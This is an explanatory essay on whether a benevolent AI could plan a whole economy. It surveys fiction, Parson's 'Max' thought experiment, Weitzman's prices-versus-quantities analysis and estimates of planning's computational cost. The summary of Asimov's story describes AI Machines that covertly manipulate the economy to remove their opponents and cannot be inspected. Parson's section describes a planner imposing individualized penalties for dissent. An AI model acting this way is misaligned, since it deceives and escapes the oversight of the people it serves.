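# Could a benevolent superintelligence run production and distribution, and who would build it?

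## What would it mean for an AI to manage production and distribution?

An AI planner is an artificial intelligence system that has authority to allocate goods and run infrastructure for a whole society, and whose stated aim is human welfare. Nobody has built one. Novelists and social reformers have described such systems since at least 1950. The idea appeared mostly in fiction until advances in AI led economists and AI researchers to discuss it seriously.

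The definition covers a system's scope, authority and aim. The scope includes production (what farms and factories make, and from which materials), distribution (who receives the output) and the infrastructure that both depend on, such as power grids, water and freight. A system that runs only a country's electricity grid does not qualify. The system must also make the final decisions. If an AI recommends a hospital for one town and a minister can build it in another, the AI is only an adviser. The stated aim must be human welfare, rather than an owner's profit or a state's strength, but a system may have welfare written into its specification and pursue something else.

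An AI with authority over allocation need not choose the goals. Citizens might vote on how much weight to give care for the old relative to schooling for the young, and the AI would work out which clinics get which nurses. It would still be an AI planner, even if people kept a reserve power to stop or correct it, just as a central bank still sets interest rates even though a parliament can rewrite its mandate.

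Some more modest arrangements are easy to confuse with this one. In one, common among proposals for sharing AI wealth, a few companies own AI systems that do most of the work and send every citizen a monthly payment, either by choice or under a tax. People spend the money as they like, the owners still decide what their machines make, and no AI allocates anything for society as a whole. A large retailer also plans on a considerable scale. Its software decides how much stock to hold and which warehouse gets it, without the warehouses paying each other. But the retailer buys from outside suppliers, loses customers to rivals if it plans badly, and plans for profit.

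An AI that manages production and distribution is hardest to distinguish from a tool that carries out a government's orders. A ministry might tell an AI to deliver a fixed quota of fertiliser to each province. The AI chooses the routes, but the ministry still manages distribution because it decided who gets the fertiliser. In practice the distinction could become unclear, since officials who lack the time or knowledge to check the AI's recommendations may end up approving all of them.

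### Plans, prices and superintelligence

Central planning means that one authority decides what an economy produces and who gets it, in place of many separate buyers and sellers. In a market, much of the coordination happens through prices. If frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price of coffee rises. Some drinkers switch to tea, cafés waste less, and growers elsewhere pick beans they would otherwise have left on the bush. None of them needs to know about the frost. A central planner would have to find out about it, work out who can most easily do without coffee, and arrange for them to do so. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind could gather the facts needed for this. To act on its conclusions, the planner could set quantities or prices, or it could correct the prices that a market produces, as Edward Parson proposed in the thought experiment *Max*.

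Prices leave out externalities, however, which are costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. If a mill sells cheap cloth and its smoke makes the neighbours ill, neither the mill nor its customers pay for the illness, so the cloth is too cheap and the mill makes too much of it. Governments respond with taxes and rules, usually one problem at a time. Much of the appeal of a planner that aims at welfare is that it could in principle account for the neighbours' health in every decision. It could also supply people according to need, which is another large part of its appeal, whereas a market supplies those who can pay.

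People who hope for an AI planner usually assume it would be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but no publicly known system is superintelligent.

Greater ability would not by itself make a system benevolent. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It is difficult partly because developers train current systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out each rule, so they cannot determine a system's aims by reading its code.

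### Forerunners

Isaac Asimov (1950) described an early and unusually complete version of the idea in *I, Robot*. In the book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", which Deseret News (2026) places in the year 2052, four computers called the Machines each direct one regional economy in a world of 3.3 billion people. They work out where factories should be built, how much labour a canal will need, and which flavours of yeast-based food the public will want next. Famine and unemployment have ended. Stephen Byerley, the official who co-ordinates the four regions, says that owning factories has become "obsolescent", because owners can use them only as the Machines direct.

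Formally, the Machines only give advice. Small faults have begun to appear, such as a surplus of twenty thousand tons of steel and a canal that is two months late, and Byerley suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the advice to discredit it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, replies that ignoring it achieves nothing. Each act of disobedience becomes data for the next problem, and the Machine adjusts its next answer just enough that an executive who disobeys it still arrives at the best result. She says the Machines are causing the faults themselves, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs. Nobody can check this, because each Machine is the result of ten rounds in which engineers used one electronic brain to design a more complicated one, and no human can now inspect the product.

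Asimov's story sharpens the definition, though it is not evidence about real computers. His Machines are planners even though they have no power to enforce anything, so "authority" has to mean authority in practice. They also cannot plan with knowledge that people are unable to put into words. Experienced cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and touching it with the tongue, but they cannot explain what they are testing for. The Machine therefore has no data to use, and the buyers keep their jobs.

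Jacque Fresco, an American designer who founded The Venus Project, proposed a system that is a full AI planner in scope, authority and aim. *Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) describes a "resource-based economy" without money, in which all the world's resources are a common inheritance and people collect goods free of charge from distribution centres. Probes in the soil would track water and nutrients, and similar sensors throughout industry would feed computers that keep production in balance with use. Fresco compared this arrangement to the nervous system, since the body responds to an infected toe without its cells deliberating first. People would take a smaller and smaller part in decisions, and society would move towards machine decision-making "to manage all resources, serving the common good".

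Fresco's proposal is weakest on what the system should aim for. He did ask what end a culture should serve, but held that once the well-being of all people and the protection of the environment replace money as the goal, the answers "become readily available". Some of them do, such as whether a field is dry, which a probe can establish. But more probes will not settle whether the water should go to that field or to the town next to it. Fresco also quickly dismissed the fear of machines, writing that none had ever acted against human beings on its own outside science fiction, and that the danger lay in people who misuse them. That was reasonable for machines that people program and direct, but it is less convincing for systems whose behaviour comes out of training.

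The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation of thirty trillion people and many AIs, the most powerful of which are called Minds. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained the economics behind the novels and stated his belief, which he acknowledged was unfashionable, that a planned economy can be both more productive and more morally desirable than a market. He objected that a market cannot distinguish between unused material and conscious beings who suffer. But he also thought that every planned economy in history had lacked the vital participation of ordinary citizens, who should have a continual and decisive role in choosing the goals and designing the plans.

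Most citizens of the Culture live on enormous ring-shaped habitats, and an AI at the hub of each ring runs, or helps to run, its transport, manufacturing and maintenance. Anyone may call a vote on any issue. Everyone affected by the outcome, human or machine, has one vote, and the hub AI or another supervising machine usually carries out the result. Humans take turns serving, more as liaisons than as executives.

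It is unclear how much the voting decides. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a more critical essay in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds simply as governing the worlds that people live on. Banks's own account partly supports that reading. The hub is also the habitat's library, general information point and communications switchboard, so voters learn about an issue through the same AI that will act on their decision. Banks also conceded that people aboard starships can vote on only a narrow range of things, although even the most arrogant ship will "at least pretend to listen".

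Aaron Bastani, a left-wing British writer, published *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* in 2019. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism—A Review* (2019), he describes communism as a society without work, in which abundance has replaced scarcity and labour and leisure blend together. Machines would do the production. *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?* (Dale, 2019) lists the technologies involved: automation, ever cheaper solar power, meat grown in vats, and metals from asteroids. Bastani expects them to bring about "extreme supply", in which everything becomes permanently cheaper. Human institutions would still handle allocation. The state would provide basic services free at the point of use, local public banks would lend for social value as well as returns, and public bodies would favour local and worker-owned firms when buying.

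Bastani's programme therefore does not call for an AI planner, though it often comes up in discussions of one. Quillette's reviewer, a free-market economist, objects that Bastani would pursue abundance through a state-dominated economy of a kind that has failed more than two dozen times, and that he never makes clear what it would lead to. Dale, a critic of capitalism, doubts the abundance itself. By Bastani's own account, it depends on asteroid mining, without which the earth's limits would keep scarcity in place. Dale's objection also applies beyond Bastani's book. If abundance is only partial, somebody has to decide who gets what is still scarce, and automating the factories does not settle who should decide.

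Of these writers, Banks has had the most attention from the people who now run technology companies. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collected their remarks. Elon Musk has claimed to be a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described best, and runs a family office (a private firm that manages a rich person's money) named after the novel *Excession*. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for a public reading list. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called the Culture series "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "the Culture's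 values are a winning strategy".

Several critics whom Boucher and McAvan cite suspect that these readers have misunderstood the books, since Banks was a socialist who openly hated the super-rich. Boucher and McAvan themselves worry that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and so give company leaders an attractive way to talk about AI that leaves out democratic control. They caution against treating the fiction as the cause of what the companies do. Liking a novel is weak evidence of what someone intends, and none of these remarks commits the speaker to handing over an economy, or a company, to a machine.

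### Three tests

A benevolent AI planner could exist only if three conditions were met. First, the system would have to obtain the facts about billions of goods and people and compute a workable plan from them. Second, somebody would have to define people's good precisely enough for a machine to act on, and the machine would have to pursue it. Third, somebody with the money, computing power and political position to build such a system would have to choose to build it.

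A planner could pass one of these tests and fail the others. It could run supply chains superbly and still let a province starve if its aim gave that province no weight. A planner with exactly the right aim could fail for lack of data. Even a system with the right aim and the ability to achieve it might never get built, because the people able to build it do better without it. A ruler or a company might instead install a poor planner because it keeps them in charge, and call it benevolent.

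In Asimov's story, the Machines are able to run the economy, but people have to take their benevolence on trust. Calvin says that humanity's ultimate good might be a pastoral life with fewer people, or even a society of castes, and that only the Machines know. Asimov, Fresco and Banks differ on who would build a planner or submit to one. Asimov's factory owners mostly follow the Machines because it is the wisest course, while directors who hate being "the Machine's office-boy" resist. Fresco expected people in positions of advantage to hold back change, as they would in any society, and wanted to begin with a single experimental city. Banks had the Culture's founders break away from states and corporations in ships and habitats that were nearly self-sufficient, and so hard to control from outside. He thought that on a planet, the superior forces of the state or corporation would tend to win.

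## Would it issue orders, set prices or correct a market?

How hard the three tests would be to pass depends on what the planner does. An AI that tells every refinery how much to produce needs different facts and holds a different kind of power from one that only adds a tax at the pump. Edward Parson, a law professor at UCLA, worked through the alternatives in *Max* (2020), using an imaginary AI of that name.

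Parson gave Max unlimited computing power, so it can solve any precisely stated planning problem. Its data is limited, and Parson called data the weakest link in the chain. Goods are still scarce in Max's world. People choose for themselves what to consume, partly because that choice is too close to basic liberty to give up, and partly because Max learns what people want from their choices. Far fewer people work than today, but enough do that somebody has to organise and motivate them. Max need not be superintelligent, and people still control it.

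Under every version of Max, consumers would still have money and shops would still have prices, however the factories were run. Goods are scarce, so if people are free to choose among them, each person needs a budget, which limits the total they can have but lets them decide what to spend it on.

The assumption about work looks the most fragile, given how fast AI is improving. *What Will Remain for People to Do?* gives three reasons why some jobs could survive even if machines did everything better. People might keep tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest, tasks that customers prefer a person to do, and tasks that call for human moral judgement. Parson's case against one kind of planner depends on at least some of this being true, as the next few pages show.

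### A litre of fuel under three planners

Quantity Max works like an old-fashioned central planning office that never miscalculates. It sends a refinery crude oil, workers and equipment, and tells it how many litres to deliver, on which day and to which depot. It then divides the depot's fuel among filling stations. Drivers pay for the fuel at the pump, but it has no price at any earlier stage.

The refinery's manager knows things about the plant that Max does not, so she can meet her quota with dirtier fuel, overstate how much crude she lost in processing and sell the difference, or drive her workers too hard. Max could dictate the process in more detail, but then there is little reason to have a manager, and Parson doubts that anyone would want the job. He rejects Quantity Max because of this problem, which more computing power does not solve because the difficulty is not in the calculation.

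The economist Martin Weitzman was less sure that incentives are an argument against orders. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), he pointed out that a producer with a fixed quota has just as much reason to cut costs as one with a fixed price, as long as the producer bears part of the cost and the planner can check what it spent. He also noted that private companies almost never use prices to allocate resources internally. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and went back to ordinary planning.

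Parson and Weitzman therefore disagree less about incentives than about how much a manager can hide. If machines ran the refinery and hid nothing, most of Parson's objection would disappear. He accepts this, since the obstacle seems impossible to overcome to him only where human managers keep some discretion. The objection could return in another form if each firm had its own AI manager, which might care more about the firm's wealth than about Max's goals.

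Price Max gives no orders to the refinery. It sets the price of everything the refinery buys and sells, from crude oil and tanker hire to wages and finished fuel, and it sets the price at the pump too. The manager decides how much to make and keeps at least part of the profit, so she has a reason to look for cheaper crude and waste less of it. Before a holiday weekend, Max raises the price of fuel just enough that the filling stations do not run dry. (The economist Oskar Lange proposed a price-setting board in the 1930s, but it would have left wages and consumer goods to the market.)

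To get those prices right, Max has to know how much crude there is, what each refinery could do with it and what drivers would give up for another litre. It also has to suppress black markets, because a station that sold fuel at its own price would undermine the prices Max set. After all this, most of Max's prices would still be close to those a market would have produced. Parson compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character independently writes *Don Quixote* again.

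Under Pigovian Max, the refinery, the wholesaler and the filling station bargain over prices as they do now. The name comes from the economist A. C. Pigou. A Pigovian tax is a charge equal to the harm a sale does to people outside it, and a Pigovian subsidy is a payment equal to the benefit. If the station posts a price of £1.40 a litre and Max values the harm from burning that litre at 30 pence, the driver sees both figures before she buys and pays £1.70. Max could charge for the refinery's own smoke earlier, when the refinery sells the fuel, much as governments collect value-added tax at each stage of production.

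Max would also take the excess that monopolies earn, which economists call a rent. For example, if the only filling station for eighty kilometres charges far more than it needs to stay open, Max would take the difference. Parson expects that firms would then put less effort into becoming monopolies, because they could not keep the proceeds. The right tax on fuels that do enormous harm might eventually drive them out of use, and Max would have to phase it in slowly enough not to ruin the businesses and households that depend on them.

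Pigovian Max is Parson's favourite. It gets most of its information from prices that people have already worked out, and leaves them free to trade. But it relies on people not distorting those prices once they know that Max will adjust them. Buyers and sellers might rig the first price to get a better adjustment, or bargain less hard. They might also overlook a trade that a subsidy would have made worthwhile. Parson admits that Max might then have to check some prices by calculating them independently, which is the work it was supposed to avoid.

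Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, which criticises Max by name, objects that such schemes ignore how property, prices and profit generate information and guide innovation. This seems too harsh about prices, since Pigovian Max uses market prices, but the objection is stronger for profit. A refinery that invents a cheaper process will earn unusually high profits until its rivals catch up, and from outside those profits can look just like a monopolist's rent. If Max takes them, firms have less reason to invent. Parson suggests that Max could pay inventors with prizes or a premium on later uses of their work, but Max would then have to judge what each invention is worth.

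### When an order beats a price

Parson chose between orders and prices by asking how managers would behave. Weitzman set that question aside and asked how much each method loses when the planner is mistaken about costs.

If the planner knew everything, it would not matter whether it issued orders or set prices. The best output of fuel is the point where one more litre costs as much to make as it is worth. The planner could order that output, or announce the cost of the last litre as a price and let refineries work out how much to sell. Both methods require the same information and lead to the same output. The results can differ when the planner has to guess at costs and cannot revise its instruction for a while. An order keeps output fixed even if fuel turns out to be expensive to make, while a price lets refineries adjust output, perhaps by too much.

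Weitzman derived a formula for the difference:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of a price over an order. If it is negative, the order is better. The other symbols describe marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, and marginal benefit, which is what one more unit is worth:

- σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, so it is large when the planner's estimates are poor.
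- C″ measures how quickly marginal cost rises as output grows.
- B″ measures how quickly marginal benefit changes as output grows. It is negative, because each extra litre is worth a little less than the one before.

The formula treats both curves as quadratics near the planned output and assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the result because it hurts both methods equally.

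Suppose we measure fuel in millions of litres a day and marginal cost in pence per litre. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 pence above or below the planner's estimate, so σ² is 4. Each extra million litres raises marginal cost by 2 pence, so C″ is 2. If B″ is −1, then Δ = 4 × (−1 + 2) / (2 × 4) = 0.5, so setting a price is better than issuing an order by half a million pence, or £5,000, a day. If B″ is −3, then Δ = 4 × (−3 + 2) / (2 × 4) = −0.5, so the order is better by the same amount.

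Suppose the fuel costs 2 pence a litre more to make than the planner thought. Refineries facing a fixed price cut their output by a million litres, while refineries under orders do not cut it at all. If B″ is −1, the ideal cut is two-thirds of a million litres, so the fixed price comes closer to the ideal than the order does. If B″ is −3, people miss the lost fuel much more and the ideal cut is only 400,000 litres, so the order comes closer.

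Whether a price or an order is better depends only on how steep the marginal benefit curve is relative to the marginal cost curve. A price is better when marginal benefit is flatter, and an order is better when it is steeper. Weitzman (2019) showed in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that under certain conditions the same rule holds when several governments regulate pollution that crosses their borders, so it might also hold for a world with several planners.

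Orders tend to work better than prices where a small shortage does a lot of damage. Weitzman's example is a specialised ball bearing. If a factory makes too few, the machines and workers waiting for them stand idle, and the loss is far greater than the value of the missing bearings. He made the same argument about rescue flights in an emergency, when setting a price would leave the number of available aircraft uncertain. Prices do better when many producers have unrelated costs, because a single price moves production towards those with lower costs.

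This complicates Parson's preference for Pigovian Max. A planner might reasonably tax ordinary driving but order that a fixed amount of diesel be reserved for hospital generators. Parson partly allows for this, since he lets Max start with a pollution limit and then look for taxes that keep the economy within it.

Weitzman agreed that the choice between prices and quantities would not matter if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. A very capable AI might meet the first condition by correcting its instructions every few seconds, but that would not make refineries and drivers respond any faster. Frequent corrections may even favour quantities. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, studied permits that firms can save or trade across time. A firm will not sell a permit cheaply today if it expects a higher price next year, so a government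 can steer today's price by adjusting future quantities. In their basic model, this achieves the best possible result in every period, which a price that stays fixed between updates cannot do. This approach works only if the government is trying to maximise net benefits.

In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity…*, Weitzman compared selling a scarce good with giving everyone an equal ration, as ways to get it to the people who need it most. Prices do relatively better when people's wants differ widely but their incomes are similar. If a nurse who drives to night shifts needs ten times as much petrol as her neighbour and earns about the same, she will outbid him. If everyone needs roughly the same amount of heating oil but some people are far richer, equal rations do more for those in need. A planner that also evened out incomes would therefore have less reason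 to ration. As a compromise for goods like petrol, when the total supply is known, Weitzman suggested giving out ration tickets and letting people resell them.

### Free goods and machines that trade

All three versions of Max keep money, whereas in Fresco's plan people take what they want from distribution centres. Parson sets this possibility aside because he doubts that even unlimited computing power would create unlimited material goods.

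Under free taking, the driver fills her tank and leaves. That works without rationing only if drivers stop wanting fuel before the oil or the clean air runs out. Otherwise the system has to make people queue or give each person an allowance, which is a budget again if they can spend it on whatever they like. Free taking looks much more realistic for things people want only a limited amount of, such as tap water or bread. The AI would still have to decide what to make and where to send it, so production would look a lot like Quantity Max.

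Positional goods, such as the best seat in a theatre or first place in a competition, would stay scarce even if factories could make anything, because their value depends on other people not having them. A planner could build more theatres but still couldn't put everyone in the front row. Parson considers this perhaps the most decisive limit on abundance. Imas (*What will be scarce?*, 2026) also expects scarcity to change form rather than disappear.

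Some experiments suggest that people value a product more when others can't have it. According to *What will be scarce?*, Imas and Madarasz found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some of them, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. Imas and Mandel found that exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to that of AI-made art. Experiments with people raised in a market economy cannot show how a generation raised in abundance would behave, but the desire for exclusivity would have to weaken a great deal before allocation stopped mattering.

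Human effort may become one of the scarce things. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that an event without human performers would not fully count as a concert, however well robots can play. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a status symbol. A planner that gave everything else away would still need a way to allocate seats at a popular singer's concert. It could auction them, draw lots or let people take turns, and people would probably disagree about which was fair.

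The other design that Parson leaves out has no central planner. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that people will keep some economic value for a while, but that AI will eventually become so effective and cheap that today's economic arrangements stop making sense. One replacement he suggests is "a capitalist economy of AI systems", which would give people resources according to what the AI systems judge worth rewarding. Those judgements would ultimately derive from human values.

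In that world, an AI refinery sells fuel to an AI haulier at whatever price they agree on, and the driver gets whatever money the AI systems decide she deserves. Amodei offers this as one possibility among several, including a large basic income, and says that all of them have "tons of possible problems". Elsewhere in the essay, he doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy and says that governments should not hand over economic policy even if it could. He finds it more plausible that AI finance ministers and central bankers could speed up growth in poor countries by changing a few important policies, as human officials in East Asia once did.

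AI systems would plausibly trade with each other. In the *AI Agent Economics* (2026) experiments, AI agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep running began to produce, exchange and negotiate without being told to. They sometimes gave each other temporary support. But those agents had something to offer one another. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Koh (2025) treats the institutions that such markets would need as an open question, even when people still take part in the markets.

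Amodei's suggestion requires little planning from any single system, but it relies heavily on all of them to give to people, which is the harder part. *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* accepts that a society of machines could develop something like trust, reputation and even affection, but finds no good reason to be confident that humans would be included. Workers can strike and customers can buy elsewhere, but people who live on what machines choose to give them can do neither, so what they receive depends entirely on the machines' values.

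### One price for everyone or a price for each person

Pigovian Max is the least demanding of Parson's three versions, provided it charges one rate for each kind of product, or perhaps one for each product in each place. It has to estimate harms and rents, and leaves most other judgements to buyers and sellers. Parson also suggests narrower versions that would be even less demanding. Max could supervise only the largest firms, or only industries that do unusual harm. A "Capital Max" would only direct investment, possibly in competition with private investors.

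Quantity Max has the most formal power, because it compels production and exchange and might also have to compel people to work. Parson thinks the Pigovian version could be compatible with a liberal democracy, since it resembles an elaborate sales tax. That depends on whether Max calculates an adjustment for a whole class of sales or for each sale separately.

There are good reasons to tax each sale separately. Suppose a driver would pay up to £2.00 for a litre of fuel and the station would sell it for £1.50. Max could take 20 pence of the difference as tax and the sale would still go ahead. If another driver would pay only £1.60, Max could take 5 pence from that sale, whereas a flat tax of 20 pence would have prevented it. The government would raise money without stopping any worthwhile trade. Max could also charge poor buyers a little less and pay poor sellers a little more, so that every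 transaction slightly reduced inequality.

To do this, Max has to know who is buying and what they would be willing to pay. Parson says people would have hardly any more privacy from Max than from "an omniscient deity", but he is more worried about what Max could do with the knowledge. It might begin by taxing firms whose managers make their workers miserable, which many people would welcome. But it could tax people the same way for being bad-tempered or for holding an unpopular religious belief. By setting the pay for a person's work and the price of everything she buys, it could exercise what Parson calls "unassailable, individualized tyranny". He thinks Max could easily go from correcting real harms to rewarding docility and obedience.

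Such a system could punish a driver for attending a protest by charging her more for fuel and food, without forbidding her anything. Parson wants people to have explanations, independent review and compensation when Max gets something wrong, but a person has to suspect a mistake before she can ask for a review. When a filling station posts one price for everyone, drivers can see what their neighbours pay. If each driver gets a different price, they would struggle to tell a penalty from an ordinary adjustment.

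A safer Pigovian Max would not know who was buying. It could not tailor taxes to each buyer or favour the poor in each sale, though a government could still help the poor by giving them money. Max could still charge more for fuel in a smoggy city than in a windy village, because that requires only the location of the pump.

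## Could it compute a plan for a whole economy?

Whether a planner issues orders or sets prices, it has to work out how much of everything to make. Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. In 1967 Oskar Lange, who had proposed a price-setting board three decades earlier, wrote that an electronic computer would give the answer "in less than a second" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*). Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) repeats a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine alone.

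Part of the gap is between people and machines, but much of it arises because "planning" covers several calculations, some far harder than others. We can compare these calculations by assuming that the planner already has every fact it needs. Many of Hayek's followers would reply that this assumption ignores the real obstacle, which is knowledge rather than computation.

### Adding up the inputs

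The easiest calculation starts with a list of the goods that people should end up with, and finds what industry must produce to deliver them. Wassily Leontief, an economist who published tables of the American economy in the 1930s, gave it a compact form:

x = Ax + d

Here d is the list of final demands, x is the list of total outputs, and A is a table of recipes. Each column of A gives the amount of every good that goes into one unit of output, so Ax is what industry uses up itself. Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity, with these recipes:

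| | To make one unit of steel | To make one unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Electricity used | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Households want 60 units each of steel and electricity. If industry made only 60 of each, it would use up half of its own output, since it needs 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 units of steel and also 30 of electricity. So the planner raises both targets to 90. The extra 30 units of each good need inputs too, which takes the targets to 105, then 112.5, then 116.25. Each round halves the remaining gap to 120, where the targets settle. At that level industry uses 24 + 36 = 60 units of steel and 48 + 12 = 60 of electricity, which leaves 60 of each for households.

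The rounds settle only if the economy can make more than it uses. If making a unit of steel took more than a unit of steel, counting the steel used to supply the electricity, the targets would grow forever.

### Choosing what to make

Leontief's equation does not show whether the economy has enough workers to carry out the plan, or whether a different list of goods would have been better. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, developed linear programming to make such choices after encountering them in factories.

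Suppose a district can make x pumps and y heaters. A pump is worth 3 and a heater is worth 2. Each takes one unit of labour, but a pump takes two units of energy and a heater takes one. The district has 100 units of labour and 150 of energy. The planner's problem is to make 3x + 2y as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

- labour: x + y ≤ 100
- energy: 2x + y ≤ 150

If the district makes only pumps, it runs out of energy after 75 of them, which are worth 225. If it makes only heaters, it runs out of labour after 100, which are worth 200. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses all the labour and energy and is worth 250.

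With one more unit of energy, the district could make 51 pumps and 49 heaters, worth 251, which is 1 more than before. The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much the best attainable result would improve with one more unit of it, so energy has a shadow price of 1. Labour also has a shadow price of 1 here. These prices hold only within a range. Once the district has 200 units of energy, labour is the only limit, and more energy would not improve the result.

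Shadow prices let a manager judge a new idea without seeing the whole plan. If somebody proposes a fan that takes one unit of labour and three of energy, its inputs cost 4 at shadow prices, so the fan is worth making only if its value is more than 4. Price Max would let managers make this judgment by announcing prices. But the values of 3 and 2 have to be set before the problem is solved, because solving it does not supply them.

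### How the cost grows

A problem with two products can be solved by hand. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, starts from an estimate that the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a linear programme with about that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop, and Shalizi generously cut this to one second.

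The plan needs a separate variable for every product in every place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow unless the plan includes transporting it. With a thousand places, 12 million variables become 12 billion. The running time of the best methods that Shalizi considered rises roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long, and a one-second calculation would take about a thousand years. Planning for the dates when people need goods would multiply the variables again.

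Accepting a rougher answer would save the planner little time. In Shalizi's formula, relaxing the permitted error from one part in a million to one part in a thousand only halves the computing time. As far as anyone knew, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan, so Price Max, which would compute prices and leave the quantities to managers, would have as much arithmetic to do as Quantity Max.

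Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, reached a much more optimistic estimate. They assumed an economy with 10 million products and a mid-1980s supercomputer that carried out 200 million instructions a second. The computer would have needed about 1.5 million years to solve Leontief's equation by the standard textbook method, but only about three years by repeated approximation, like the rounds that led to 120 units of steel.

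They then observed that almost all of the table is blank. A loaf of bread, for example, needs flour and an oven but no ball bearings or shoes. If each product has about 100 direct inputs and the computer skips the blanks, 20 rounds take 20 billion steps, or 200 billion instructions at ten per step, which the computer would finish in about 17 minutes. By the same arithmetic, a single core of a recent desktop processor, at five billion operations a second, would need around 40 seconds.

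Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, tried something similar on a desktop computer with invented data. Even with 50,000 industrial goods, 5,000 final goods and up to 2,000 inputs for each, the computer solved the equation in under 20 seconds.

Shalizi accepted the arithmetic but denied that it amounted to planning. In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he pointed out that Cockshott's method assumes somebody has already decided how much of everything to make and picked one recipe for each good. It can calculate the 120 units of steel, but it can't determine that 50 pumps and 50 heaters should be made. A planner couldn't just pick the most efficient recipe for each good, because a recipe that saves cotton may use more plastic, and the better choice depends on what cotton and plastic are worth elsewhere. Adding up the inputs is one step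 a planner would repeat many times while searching for a plan.

Shalizi seems right about this, but his estimate of a thousand years is out of date. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that a linear programme can be solved in time that grows roughly as the 2.37th power of its size. With that exponent, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 13 million times as long, and Shalizi's estimate falls to five months. Their method is too cumbersome to use in practice. A newer family of solvers, such as Google's PDLP, is more practical. These solvers repeatedly multiply the table by a list of numbers. They can skip the blanks, as Cottrell and Cockshott did, and share the work among many chips, though the number of rounds they need varies enormously from problem to problem.

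Computers have improved as well. *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023) gives the speed of Frontier, an American supercomputer, as 1.1 billion billion operations a second. That is about 220 million times as fast as one desktop core. If Shalizi's original few minutes were three minutes on one core, multiplying by 30 billion and dividing by 220 million gives about seven hours. This is a best case because it assumes the work divides perfectly among tens of thousands of processors. Shalizi doubted that it would, because the tables that split easily have a special structure, and economies have no particular reason to share it.

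He wrote that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle", and that the range of things people can plan will widen as computers improve. *Planned Economies* (2021, last revised April 2025) still holds that the work of planning grows faster than the number of things planned. He was tempted to conclude that planning stops being worthwhile beyond some natural size, but held back because that would count only the added work of planning on a larger scale and none of the benefits.

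### Eight billion shoppers

A separate dispute is about distributing goods that already exist. In 2013 Lucas Engelhardt, an economist who favours free markets, imagined a planner that knows exactly how much every person would enjoy every good and wants to maximise total enjoyment. He calculated that, for 80,000 goods and six billion people, the 500 fastest supercomputers together would need 10.5 quintillion years to find the best distribution.

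Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, cut the computing time to about five minutes on one supercomputer. His method gives everyone an equal share, then moves each good from people who would benefit less than average from another unit to people who would benefit more. On a desktop, it needed three or four rounds regardless of the problem's size.

Cwik and Engelhardt replied that Cottrell had treated every good separately, whereas a baseball bat is worth more to someone who also has a ball. They let every good affect the value of every other, and raised the numbers to 8.2 billion consumers (counting businesses) and the 373 million products on Amazon. They calculated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 108,529 years to do the computation.

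That figure appears to be a thousand times too large. The formula requires about three operations per person for every pair of goods, or 3.4 × 10²⁷ in total. At a billion billion operations a second, one round takes about 109 years. The assumption that every pair of goods interacts matters even more. Very few of Amazon's other 373 million products change what a baseball bat is worth. If each good interacted with 100 others, a round would take about 15 minutes.

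Neither side thinks anyone should build this planner. Cottrell calls it absurd to suppose that planners could know everyone's preferences, and says almost all socialists have wanted some kind of market for consumer goods. Cwik and Engelhardt see this as a concession, because they think a planner that relies on shops has given up central planning. But an AI that ran the factories would still decide what most of the economy does even if people chose what to buy, as they do in all three versions of Max.

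### Factories that nobody can half build

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth pump takes as much labour and energy as the first, and that any plan between two workable plans is also workable. Shalizi gives the counterexample of a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs fuel, pilots and air-traffic controllers however few people board. The planner cannot run a tenth of a flight. Steel mills, assembly lines and software also cost a lot before the first unit appears, but each later unit is comparatively cheap.

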